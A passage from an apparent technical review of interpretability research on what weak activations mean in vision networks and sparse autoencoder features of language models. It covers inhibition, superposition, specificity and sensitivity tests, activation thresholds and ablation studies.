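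Zhou and colleagues applied the method to features that a transcoder had learned from DINOv3, a recent image model. For one feature, they ordered the generated images by activation. At lower activations, the images showed green surfaces and lines like a tennis court's, often with no clear ball. At higher activations, they consistently showed a prominent tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only a visualisation of the maximum would take the feature for a tennis-ball detector and miss its weaker response to court-like surfaces.

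The researchers present this as a single illustration. It resembles the progressive specialisation that La Rosa and colleagues found in ResNet18, where lower activations often matched the surroundings of the object that caused the highest ones. But the images alone don't prove that the court activates the feature, because courts and balls tend to occur together and a few blurred pixels of ball could be responsible. Removing the lines or the green surface and measuring the activation again would help to settle this.

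The researchers scored each image by adding 30% of its activation map's maximum to 70% of the average of the map's positive values. As with a plain mean, some low scores may come from images with a small patch that activates the feature strongly.

The choice of diffusion model also affects the pictures. When Zhou and colleagues used a model trained only on faces, the average image-quality score over 100 features fell from 0.58 to 0.48. The choice probably affects the content most at low activations, because the feature then has only a weak effect on the image and the diffusion model determines more of it.

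Their other measurements are of little use for studying very small activations. For a feature that seems to respond to heart shapes, the average activation was about 0.001 without any pull towards high activations. The three settings they tested gave averages of 6.2, 10.3 and 16.2, so even the lowest was 38% of the highest.

For most units, collecting weak activations from real images is also faster than generating them. Generating one image took 96 seconds on an H100 GPU, so 100 images for each of ten levels would take about 27 hours. Running all of ImageNet through the network took 71 minutes, and a single run provides images at every level that occurs in the dataset. Generation is more useful for combinations that the dataset lacks, such as an empty court in an unusual colour.

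### Weak excitation and cancelled excitation

Looking at weakly activating inputs doesn't reveal how the small value arises. An activation of 0.5 can result from an excitation of 0.6 and an inhibition of 0.1, or from an excitation of 20.5 and an inhibition of 20. In the second case, the input may contain a clear example of what x* shows, together with something that suppresses the response, so it would be wrong to call it a weak version of x*.

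Hamblin and colleagues illustrate the purpose of inhibition with a banana detector. A duck's bill can look a lot like a banana, so a useful detector must avoid responding to it. It could do this with negative weights from features that occur in ducks but not in bananas.

To study such cases, the researchers looked for *maximally tense images*, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit at the same time. They started with attribution. If hᵢ is the output of unit i in an earlier layer, its contribution to f is

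Sᵢ = hᵢ × ∂f/∂hᵢ

They then added up the positive and negative contributions separately:

E⁺ = the sum of all positive Sᵢ

E⁻ = the sum of the absolute values of all negative Sᵢ

An image is tense if E⁺ and E⁻ are both large but nearly equal. To find clear examples, the researchers took images with pre-activations just below zero and chose those with the largest E⁺ + E⁻. ReLU outputs zero for these images, but the same division works for small positive activations.

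The method assumes that E⁺ − E⁻ is close to f. For the layer directly before the unit, the two differ only by the bias. For earlier layers, Hamblin and colleagues tested the assumption on 20 output units in each of several networks, using the whole ImageNet validation set. The correlation between E⁺ − E⁻ and f was almost perfect for most layers, but dropped sharply for individual pixels and very early layers. It was also much lower in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer.

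A high correlation is less reassuring for small activations than for large ones, because adding a constant to every value doesn't change a correlation, and an error of 1 matters much more when the activation is 0.5 than when it is 50. For example, if the biases contribute −2, an activation of 0.5 corresponds to an E⁺ − E⁻ of 2.5. An analysis of weak activations should therefore report the contribution of the biases as well as E⁺ and E⁻.

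### Tense images for a curve detector

Hamblin and colleagues used contributions from the previous layer to calculate E⁺ and E⁻ for 3b:379, the curve detector that Cammarata and colleagues had studied. Both sums were close to zero for blank patches. The images for which both sums were large fell into two groups.

In some images, an exciting curve and an inhibiting curve in different places cancelled each other out. The small activation is misleading because these images do contain what x* shows. Covering the inhibiting curve should make the activation rise.

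In other images, excitation and inhibition came from different channels at the same place. These images are harder to interpret, because a map of the contributions highlights the same part of the image for both.

To see what each sum represents, Hamblin and colleagues generated one picture from the positive contributions and another from the negative ones. This removes the ambiguity in the pictures that Cammarata and colleagues had made from absolute values. Hamblin and colleagues also tested the pictures on 20 units in each of five layers. As intended, pictures from positive contributions raised the unit's activation and pictures from negative contributions lowered it.

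They also built a map of the different ways in which images excite and inhibit a unit. From 100,000 images, they selected the 10,000 with the largest contributions, arranged them so that images with similar contributions were close together, and generated a picture for each part of the map. The picture that most inhibited another neuron in the same layer, 3b:9, suggested that smooth, slowly varying patterns inhibit it. The map showed that this inhibition matters mainly for images that also excite the neuron, where it cancels some of the excitation and keeps the activation moderate.

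### Guessing what inhibits a unit

If people could work out from x* what inhibits a unit, they could predict for which inputs inhibition would cancel the excitation. Hamblin and colleagues tested this with 48 participants and 15 features from each of three layers of InceptionV1. Each feature was a direction in its layer's activations rather than a single neuron.

For each feature, participants saw the six images with the second- to seventh-highest activations. They then saw nine more images: the one with the highest activation, the one with the lowest, and seven with modest activations. They picked the image they thought activated the feature most, then the one they thought inhibited it most. After each trial they saw the correct answers.

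Participants identified the most activating image well in all three layers, but they were significantly better at identifying the most inhibiting image in the first layer than in the two later ones. In the first layer, the most inhibiting images are roughly the most activating ones with their colours reversed, such as black above orange instead of orange above black. In later layers, the two groups of images seem unrelated.

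The test suggests that knowing what activates a unit most does little to help people guess what suppresses it, at least beyond the earliest layers. It doesn't show whether people can recognise weakly activating images.

The most inhibiting images also mean less in a ReLU network than in a brain, because later layers receive the same zero however strongly an image inhibits the unit. Many neurons in the visual cortex fire even without a preferred stimulus, so inhibition can visibly lower their activity. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes running 1.2 million images through models of individual monkey neurons and collecting the most and least activating ones. The paper argues that, for neurons with graded responses, the most activating images cover only half of what determines the response. A weak response from such a neuron can mean that its preferred pattern is missing or that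 a suppressing pattern is present.

### False tension from superposition

A unit can have a large E⁺ and a large E⁻ even when the image contains nothing relevant to it. Suppose that three earlier units store four features as overlapping patterns, and that a curve detector reads them with weights of 1, 1 and −1:

| Feature in the image | Outputs of the three earlier units | E⁺ | E⁻ | Pre-activation |
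|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Text | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fur | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Text excites the detector because it activates an earlier unit that curves also activate, but the negative weight cancels this excitation. An image of text therefore looks tense, although it contains neither a curve nor anything that the detector needs to distinguish from one. If the negative weight were −0.9 instead of −1, text and fur would each give an activation of 0.1, or 5% of the response to a curve. Faint curves would not explain these small activations, because the images contain none.

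Hamblin and colleagues produced the same effect by training small networks to calculate the absolute values of six numbers, most of which were usually zero. This requires 12 hidden units, two for each number, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With 12, each input contributed only to its own output. With 10, 8 or 6, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs. These smaller networks still gave good answers when only one input was active, but their errors grew as more inputs were active at once.

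A second task showed that tension can also be genuine. The networks had to output 1 if exactly one of two inputs was on. When both are on, a hidden feature for "at least one" excites the output and a hidden feature for "both" inhibits it. This tension occurred even in a network with enough hidden units to avoid superposition. Smaller networks had both genuine and false tension.

In a full-sized network, nobody knows in advance which features are relevant to a unit, so the two kinds are hard to separate. Hamblin and colleagues reasoned that features in superposition should affect many units. They took 20 random units from each layer of InceptionV1 and collected the images with the largest contributions to each unit. In deeper layers, the same images kept appearing for different units, while the images with the highest activations were almost all different. The repeated images mostly showed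 one clear subject, such as a dog's face or an emergency vehicle, rather than a mixture.

This overlap fits superposition, but it could have a simpler cause. An image that strongly activates the whole earlier layer makes all the contributions larger, so it could rank highly for many units. Dividing each image's contributions by the overall size of the layer's activations would show how much of the overlap remains.

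Some interference is meaningful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) explains that interference between rare, largely unrelated features acts like noise, which a ReLU with a negative bias can remove. But if features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that the interference strengthens the correct response. A unit for one feature would then also respond slightly to related ones, which could explain why a feature for tennis balls would respond weakly to tennis courts.

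Superposition can also produce weights between unrelated features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) shows that this happens when two layers both store features as overlapping directions. The researchers trained the same small model twice from different random starting points. The useful connections were strong in both versions, but the interfering connections in one version were unrelated to those in the other. A similar comparison could help with weak activations, because if two networks contain matching units, small responses that appear in only one of them are more likely to be interference. Ignoring small weights is not a reliable alternative, since useful and interfering weights overlapped in size in a more realistic version of the model. The researchers describe all these results as very preliminary.

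E⁺ and E⁻ also depend on how finely we divide the contributions. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a feature that responds strongly to line breaks and weakly to some other blank space. Its largest positive weights come from a token's position in the text, which seems to have little to do with line breaks. But position also affects the feature through the network's attention layer, and the two effects add up to a roughly constant value. If position contributes 5 by one route and −4 by the other, counting the routes separately adds 5 to E⁺ and 4 to E⁻. Summing them first adds only 1 to E⁺ and nothing to E⁻.

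## Weak activations of sparse autoencoder features in language models

If superposition explains many of a neuron's small activations, undoing it should remove them. Researchers train sparse autoencoders partly to do this. They hoped each learned feature would respond to one thing over its whole range, so that its strongest examples would also describe its weak activations. The most detailed tests of this hope come from language models.

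### How a feature gets its activation

Let h be the list of numbers that a layer of the language model produces for one token. An encoder computes the activation of each feature from h, and a decoder adds the features up to approximate h again:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Feature i has its own encoder weights wᵢ, bias bᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, and c is a constant. In the original design, training minimises

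‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation, which keeps most features at zero on any given token.

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, and studied in detail an autoencoder with 4,096 features. One of the model's neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The autoencoder had eight times as many features as the model had neurons, so it could represent such kinds of text with separate features.

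The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that superposition, the idea that networks store features as overlapping directions, does not imply that each direction has a single meaning. Researchers who judge features by how easily people can explain their activations assume that both are true.

A feature is a simple function of h, consisting of one weighted sum, a bias and a ReLU, so its maximum reveals its weights. But the rest of the model computes h from the text, so knowing the weights doesn't reveal which texts activate the feature weakly.

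Text is also discrete, so gradient ascent cannot change a token slightly, as it can a pixel. The evidence therefore comes from dataset examples rather than optimised inputs. As with images, the top examples contain no optimisation artefacts but can miss whatever activates a feature weakly. Text has no equivalent of lower contrast, so a "weaker version" of a text has to mean one with less evidence for the concept, or one about something similar.

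### Arabic script and DNA

Arabic script is convenient for testing a feature because a program can recognise it. Bricken and colleagues scored each token by how much more likely it was in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were Arabic, but they made up 81% of the tokens that activated one feature. Their share was 25% when the feature was barely active and 98% when its activation was above 5.

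Three quarters of the weakest activations occurred on tokens that the program did not count as Arabic. Still, Arabic was about 190 times as common among the tokens with the weakest activations as in the training data. The top examples give the right general idea of the weak activations, but they would mislead anyone who treated every positive value as a detection of Arabic.

Weak activations of a feature for DNA sequences can look wrong because the program that checks them makes mistakes. All ten random examples with activations above 6 were DNA, while many with lower activations failed the program's test for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. When the researchers read a sample of the disagreements, they found that the feature had correctly indicated DNA in all but two. The program missed "TGG AGT", for instance, because of the space. The feature also responded to the characters that introduce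 the sequence in "5'-TCT". These characters are not DNA, but DNA should follow them, and removing the feature made the model worse at predicting what came next.

The researchers also removed the Arabic feature by subtracting its contribution from the layer's activations, then measured how the model's predictions changed. They compared two groups of texts, one with about half the activation of the other. In both groups, the feature had helped the model predict Arabic characters, and the effect was larger where the activation was higher. This supports the same interpretation at about half the activation, but the comparison does not include the barely active tokens, where the interpretation is most doubtful.

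To cover more features, one of the researchers rated examples from 11 equal-width intervals between zero and each feature's maximum activation, without knowing whether they came from a feature or a neuron. He rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons for how well they fitted an overall explanation. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the researchers regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. Higher intervals fitted better than lower ones. Many features were consistent over the whole range, but some were consistent only over the top 60%, below which they quickly became harder to interpret.

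### Specificity in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. No simple program can recognise most concepts in a model of this size. The researchers therefore asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well a feature's description fitted the text that activated it:

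| Score | Relation between the description and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout |
| 1 | Related to the text, but only vaguely or not near the activating token |
| 2 | Loosely related to the activating token, or related to the text near it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the activating token |

The researchers chose four features because they seemed easy to describe, and collected about 1,000 activations for each. Strong activations all fitted the descriptions well, but the scores for fit fell as the activations became weaker.

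One feature's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It activated more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. Another feature responded to transport infrastructure such as trains, ferries and tunnels, and it also activated weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

A weak activation that scores 1 or 2 could therefore be random, or the text could be about something similar. Four hand-picked features also don't show how quickly specificity usually falls, but the researchers applied the rubric to randomly chosen features and neurons too, and the features were significantly more specific than the neurons.

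### Five explanations for the loss of specificity

Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons why weak activations are less specific. They do not test these explanations against each other, but each leads to different predictions.

The model may use the size of an activation to represent its confidence that the concept is present. If so, weak activations should often be wrong, and they should occur where the text so far leaves room for doubt. This is often the case at the start of a passage, because language models read from left to right. The DNA feature fits this account, since it sometimes stays inactive for the first few tokens of a sequence. The share of Arabic text rises with activation, but this is weaker support, because the share of snow also rises in the two-cue unit, which doesn't represent uncertainty.

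Adding context would be a better test. "The famous red suspension bridge" could refer to the Golden Gate Bridge or to the one in Lisbon. If a weak activation represents uncertainty, adding "in San Francisco" should raise it and adding "in Lisbon" should reduce it to nearly zero.

**Central and related cases.** Alternatively, the feature may respond strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly to similar things, even when the text clearly identifies them. If so, it should still activate weakly on the bridge in Lisbon after the text has named the city. The weak responses to other San Francisco landmarks seem to fit this account better, since a text that names another landmark leaves little doubt about which one it means. But the feature could also represent the chance that the text will mention the Golden Gate Bridge next, as the DNA feature responds to "5'-" before a sequence begins. Measuring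 whether the weak activation makes the words "Golden Gate" more likely would help to distinguish these two explanations.

Some weak activations can come from imperfect training of the autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues note that a learned feature may be at a slight angle to the one they wanted to find. Suppose the feature's encoder weights have length 1 and point 10 degrees away from the intended direction, with no bias. The intended concept at a strength of 10 gives an activation of 9.8. An unrelated concept of the same strength, lying exactly in the direction of the error, gives 1.7. The error therefore barely affects strong activations but produces false weak ones.

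If this is the cause, a second autoencoder trained on the same language model should make different errors, so many of the false weak activations should disappear. Bricken and colleagues compared the Arabic feature with a matching feature (correlation 0.91) that was more specific for activations between 0 and 1. However, the matching feature came from a different language model as well as a different autoencoder, so either could have caused the improvement.

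**Interference in the language model.** Overlapping directions may also make it hard for the language model itself to activate a feature on exactly the right inputs. These errors are already present in h, so they should remain when researchers train a new autoencoder on the same model, but change when they retrain the language model from a different random start. Training two autoencoders on each of two language models would help to separate interference from imperfect training. Interference should also be detectable from the other features active on the same token. Feature j contributes fⱼ(wᵢ · dⱼ) to the weighted sum of feature i, so removing the features with the largest contributions should eliminate a weak activation that they caused.

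The feature may be specific to something its description doesn't quite capture, with the mismatch more visible at low activations. A corrected description should fit the weak activations better without fitting the strong ones worse. With DNA, a looser definition of a sequence accounted for nearly all the apparent errors. For the transport feature, "routes through or across something" might cover tunnels, bridges and through-holes, but it would also have to exclude routes that don't activate the feature, because a vague enough description would fit anything.

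More than one of these explanations may hold for the same feature. For example, the Golden Gate feature could respond weakly to similar bridges and also pick up interference.

### Setting small values to zero

Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations not to mean much. They report that rounding values below a threshold to zero can improve specificity without greatly increasing the reconstruction error. Many newer autoencoders have a threshold built in. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes two common designs:

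- JumpReLU leaves a pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Each feature learns its own threshold.
- Top-k keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero.

A JumpReLU threshold differs from a more negative bias, which would also lower the strong activations:

| Pre-activation | ReLU | ReLU with the bias lowered by 2 | JumpReLU with a threshold of 2 |
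|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

The penalty on total activation in the original design works much like the lowered bias. If only one feature is present, with strength a and a direction of length 1, the best activation f minimises (a − f)² + λf, where λ is the weight of the penalty. This gives f = a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 2, strengths of 1.5 and 10 become activations of 0.5 and 9, so the weaker goes from 15% of the stronger to about 6%. Some activations may therefore look weak partly because of the penalty.

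The autoencoder's design affects what counts as a weak activation. A JumpReLU feature has no positive values below its threshold, so its weakest activations may correspond to medium ones in an older ReLU autoencoder. In a top-k autoencoder, the same pre-activation can be kept on one token and set to zero on another because other features are stronger there. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes JumpReLU autoencoders for the Qwen3 language models, so results from 2023 and 2024 for plain ReLU features may not apply to their weak activations.

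A small increase in reconstruction error is only weak evidence that the removed values were noise, because the error depends on squared values and small values add very little to it. If a feature's positive activations follow an exponential distribution, setting the lower half of them to zero removes 15% of their sum but only 3% of the sum of their squares.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained sparse autoencoders in which every feature is either 0 or 1. They wanted to prevent the exact size of an activation from carrying uninterpretable information. They give an example from an ordinary transcoder for the small language model SmolLM2-135M. One feature responded to documentation inside Python code in the top 70% of its activations, but its lower activations came from all sorts of text.

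The binary features were easier to interpret on average, but the model predicted text less well when the researchers replaced the original layer with the binary transcoder. Some binary features were also active extremely often, one of them on more than half of all tokens, and these tended to be uninterpretable. No feature in the ordinary transcoder was active on more than 10% of tokens. When the researchers weighted features by how often they were active, the binary features were no longer easier to interpret.

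Quirke and colleagues suggest that the information from low activations had moved into these very frequent features. If so, at least some of that information was useful to the transcoder, even though people could not interpret it. But making features binary also removes the difference between a medium activation and a strong one, which could account for part of the loss in accuracy. Removing only the lowest activations would better test whether they carry information.

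Raising the threshold can also make a feature miss some of what it is used to detect. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature for errors in computer code. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that this feature also activates on many things that are not errors, and that a higher threshold would miss some real errors.

### Ranking low, medium and high activations

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested whether descriptions of features predict the order of their activations. A language model describes a feature from a few strongly activating examples. Another model then receives the description and three new texts, one each from the low, medium and high groups of that feature's activations, and ranks the texts by activation. The groups hold equal numbers of inputs because, Zhang and Wang argue, equal-width bins are too sensitive to outliers. If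 one token reaches 100 and all others stay below 10, the lowest of ten equal-width bins holds all the others.

In a test with 80 artificial features, the researchers compared each correct description with one that swapped the high and medium activations. Their method ranked the correct description higher for all 80 features, compared with 67 for predicting binned values and at most 22 for methods that only test whether a feature is active.

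Across more than 600 autoencoders, the model ranked all three examples correctly in 61.8% of questions about the most dominant quarter of features (those with the largest share of total activation) and 64.1% of questions about the rest. Guessing would give 17%. Always recognising the high example and guessing the order of the other two would give 50%. A fully correct ranking requires both recognising the high example and ordering the other two correctly, so when the model did recognise the high example, it must have ordered the other two correctly at least 62% of the time on average.

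This is fairly direct evidence that strong examples help to predict weaker activations, though not very precisely. How much it shows about weak activations also depends on what the low group contains. If most of its inputs leave the feature inactive, the test only shows that the description separates inactive inputs from active ones. Zhang and Wang break down their results by dominance rather than by which pairs the model confused, so this can't be determined from their scores.

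### Do different concepts produce different levels?

Strong and weak activations can also have different causes, each easy to identify. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how well a unit's activation level distinguishes between concepts by comparing its distributions of activations for different concepts. They used a score based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

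Suppose a feature is weakly active on 73% of positive film reviews and strongly active on the other 27%, and that the proportions are reversed for negative reviews. Its score would be 0.40. This is about the average that Fereidouni and colleagues reported in a 2025 preprint for the larger of two autoencoders on film reviews from the IMDB dataset. Their averages for the last layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B were:

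| Dataset | Model's own neurons | Autoencoder, about 16,000 features | Autoencoder, about 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Emotions | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| DBpedia (14 categories) | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The features separated concepts better than the neurons on every dataset, but plenty of overlap remained. Using a larger autoencoder or activating fewer features per token did not always help. On IMDB, the score fell by 11.5% when the number of active features dropped from 48 to 15. The comparison may favour autoencoders, because any unit that is active for only one concept gets a score of 1, which could easily happen to a feature that is active on just a few texts.

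The researchers also used activation levels to remove a concept from the model. They multiplied each activation a by 1 − P(concept | a), which suppresses the levels typical of the concept and leaves others mostly unchanged. For example, if a level is three times as common for the target concept as for the only alternative, the activation falls to a quarter of its value. In most cases, selective methods like this removed the concept more effectively than setting whole units to zero, and did less damage to other behaviour. The level of an activation therefore carries some information about which concept caused it, even in autoencoder features.

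### When clear examples fail to activate a feature

Specificity only describes inputs that activate a feature. Bricken and colleagues found that the Arabic feature missed five examples of the prefix "al-", meaning "the", and that another feature for Arabic script was active in exactly those places. A small or zero activation can therefore mean that a different feature represents the concept on that token.

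Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure than specificity, because it is difficult to generate unbiased text about a concept. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. In each language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a method that needs no description of the feature:

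1. Collect 15 texts that activate the feature. Ten are its top examples, and the other five come from a random draw that favours high activations.
2. Ask a language model to write ten similar texts.
3. Calculate the share of the new texts that activate the feature.

They applied it to a JumpReLU autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. The texts seemed adequate, because people in a blind test judged that 79% of those that had failed to activate a feature were indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples.

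Wider autoencoders had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000. One possible reason is *feature absorption*, in which a general feature such as "mathematics" stays inactive because a more specific one such as "algebra" is active instead. Adding features may therefore separate concepts better but make each feature miss more of the inputs it should respond to.

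Tian and colleagues count any positive activation as a success, regardless of its size. A new text might closely resemble the top examples and still activate the feature only weakly. Recording the size would show how often small activations come from clear examples of the concept rather than poor matches. For failures, recording the pre-activation would also be useful, because JumpReLU outputs zero whether the value is just below the threshold or far below it.

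## Measuring how much small activations affect the network

Ablation can test whether a unit's weak activations affect the rest of the network. If they don't, a picture of the unit's maximum would be enough to describe its role. A researcher replaces the unit's activation, usually with zero, runs the rest of the network as before and compares the outputs. The researcher can ablate the unit on every input and see which inputs account for the changes, or ablate it only when its activation falls within a chosen range.

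### Removing one channel at a time

In 2024, Oikarinen and Weng ablated every channel of ResNet-50, one at a time, on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. For each image x, they calculated the channel's impact:

I(x) = (ΔAcc(x) − ΔL(x)) / 2

- ΔAcc(x) is the change in accuracy. It is positive if the network classifies the image correctly only with the channel, negative if it does so only without the channel, and zero otherwise. Its size is 1 divided by the number of images that the intact network classifies correctly.
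- ΔL(x) is the loss with the channel minus the loss without it, divided by the intact network's total loss over all images. The loss is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

A positive impact means that the channel helps with that image. Oikarinen and Weng then ranked the images by the channel's activation and calculated *Top Impact*, the share of the total absolute impact that comes from the most activating fraction β of the images:

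TI(β) = (sum of |I(x)| over the top fraction β) / (sum of |I(x)| over all images)

If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β. The table gives the averages for ResNet-50's initial convolution and the four groups of layers that follow it:

| Most activating images | Initial convolution | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.11% | 0.27% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
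| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 8.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12% | 15% | 17% | 28% | 39% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 55% | 59% | 62% | 77% | 85% | 77% |

The labelling method MILAN uses only a channel's top 15 images, which make up 0.03% of the dataset and account for only 0.258% of the channel's impact. Each of these images still has 8.6 times the impact of an average image, compared with 0.45 times for an image from the less activating half.

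Oikarinen and Weng describe the impact as spread "quite evenly across all inputs". This fits the initial convolution, where a top-15 image has only 1.8 times the impact of an average one. It is less accurate for group 4, where a top-15 image has 10.6 times the impact of an average one and the less activating half of the images accounts for only 15% of the total impact.

The table ranks images but doesn't show how strongly they activate the channels. Oikarinen and Weng illustrate four channels from group 4, and in these an image needs between 14% and 19% of the maximum activation to be in the top 10%. If other channels in the group are similar, images that activate a channel at less than about a sixth of its maximum account for roughly 60% of the impact.

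### Noise, spatial means and the replacement value

Top Impact adds up the absolute values of changes in the loss, so small changes in opposite directions don't cancel. Suppose a channel lowers the loss by 0.01 on the 500 most activating images and randomly raises or lowers it by 0.001 on the other 49,500. The first 500 images, which are the top 1%, contribute 5 to the total and the rest contribute 49.5, so Top Impact is 9%. But the random changes nearly cancel, so almost all of the channel's net benefit comes from the top 1%.

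The network gives slightly different outputs without the channel, so these changes aren't measurement errors. They matter for predicting every output, but not much for understanding what the channel is useful for. Using accuracy as the measure adds to the problem, because a tiny change can reverse the prediction for an image that is hard for the network to classify. Reporting the signed sum for each group of images alongside the absolute sum would show how much of the effect is consistent.

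The ranking may also put some strong activations in the wrong group. Oikarinen and Weng ranked images by the channel's average activation over all positions, so an image with a small patch of strong activation can rank low. Some of the impact attributed to weak activations may come from such patches. This is not a problem at the end of group 4, because the network itself averages each channel over all positions before classifying the image. In earlier layers, it could partly explain why the impact looks so evenly spread.

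Zero may also be an unnatural replacement value. If a channel's average is rarely close to zero, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input that was rare in training. The usual alternative is the channel's mean activation over the dataset, μ, which Oikarinen and Weng use when they score explanations. Replacing an activation a with μ measures the effect of a relative to a typical value instead of relative to zero.

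To see how much the choice could matter, suppose that the effect on the output is proportional to the size of the change, which is a for zero and |a − μ| for the mean. Suppose also that the activations follow an exponential distribution. The top fraction β then accounts for β(1 − ln β) of the total effect with zero, and the shares compare as follows:

| Most activating images | Measured in ResNet-50, all channels | Calculated, replacing with zero | Calculated, replacing with the mean |
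|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Top 2% | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 33% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% | 85% | 53% |

Replacing activations with their mean instead of zero would hardly change the shares of the top images, but it would raise the less activating half's share of the effect from 15% to 47%. This is because an unusually low activation also affects the output, and only replacement with the mean captures that. So, at least in this simple model, replacing activations with zero does not exaggerate the importance of weak activations.

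The measured shares are very close to those calculated for zero. The match is partly a coincidence, because the measured column averages over layers that differ a lot. Still, it shows that an effect proportional to activation can produce a table much like Oikarinen and Weng's.

### The case for large activations

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic argued in 2023 that large activations have larger effects on a model's predictions, so interpreting them correctly matters most. They had found that the Arabic feature was much less specific when it was barely active.

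Their argument is strong for the model they studied, which has only one layer. The layer's output feeds almost directly into the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. Apart from a rescaling by LayerNorm, a feature with activation f changes the logits by

f × v

where v is a fixed list with one number for each possible token. Doubling the activation doubles the change in every logit.

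Bricken and colleagues give less certain reasons for deeper models. These models have many linear paths from one layer to the output, and their features may be linear at each layer. The effect must also grow roughly in proportion to the activation for small enough activations, because a smooth function is close to a straight line over a short distance. But they concede there is no "watertight argument" for larger models.

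A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that later layers compute

g = ReLU(f) − 2 ReLU(f − 1) + ReLU(f − 2)

At f = 1 this gives 1, and at f = 5 it gives 5 − 8 + 3 = 0. Ablating the unit therefore changes g when the activation is 1 but not when it is 5. Nothing suggests that trained networks often behave this way, but only an experiment can rule it out.

Even in a one-layer model, a larger change in the logits doesn't always mean a larger change in the loss. If the correct token already has a probability of 99%, raising its logit by 5 lowers the loss by only 0.01. If its probability is 10%, raising its logit by 1 lowers the loss by 0.84. A weak activation can therefore affect the loss more than a strong one if the correct token would otherwise have a low probability.

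A related problem is that a feature might be active only where other features make its preferred tokens extremely unlikely. Bricken and colleagues concluded from their ablations that this did not happen in practice. They also held the Arabic feature at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers. In such experiments, the generated text matched their interpretation of the feature. Holding the Arabic feature at a tenth of that value would test its weak activations in the same way.

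Researchers could also use the model's loss to measure how much weak activations matter across the whole autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which preserved 79% of the reduction in loss that the layer provides. Repeating the measurement with all of the autoencoder's activations below a threshold set to zero would show how much of the 79% depends on the weak ones.

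### One input and the sum over all inputs

Oikarinen and Weng's results are compatible with Bricken and colleagues' argument. Bricken and colleagues compare the effects of individual activations, while Top Impact adds up the effects across all inputs. Strong activations can each have a larger effect and still account for a small share of the total because they are rare.

The two-cue unit responds strongly to snow and weakly to dogs, but dog images supply 94% of its total activation because they are much more common. If the effect is proportional to the activation, dog images also account for 94% of the total effect, even though a snow image has on average more than three times the effect of a dog image.

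This conclusion doesn't require the effect to be exactly proportional to the activation. If the effect grew with the square of the activation, dogs would still account for 82% of it, and if it grew with the cube, they would account for 57%. Snow would account for most of the effect only if the effect grew faster than the cube, or if small activations didn't change the output of later units. For example, if activations below 3 didn't change any later unit's output, the dogs would have no effect.

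Bricken and colleagues also used contribution to expected value, which weights each activation by its size. By this measure, most of the Arabic feature's activation comes from Arabic text. Its weak activations on other text are therefore a smaller problem than they would seem from counting tokens.

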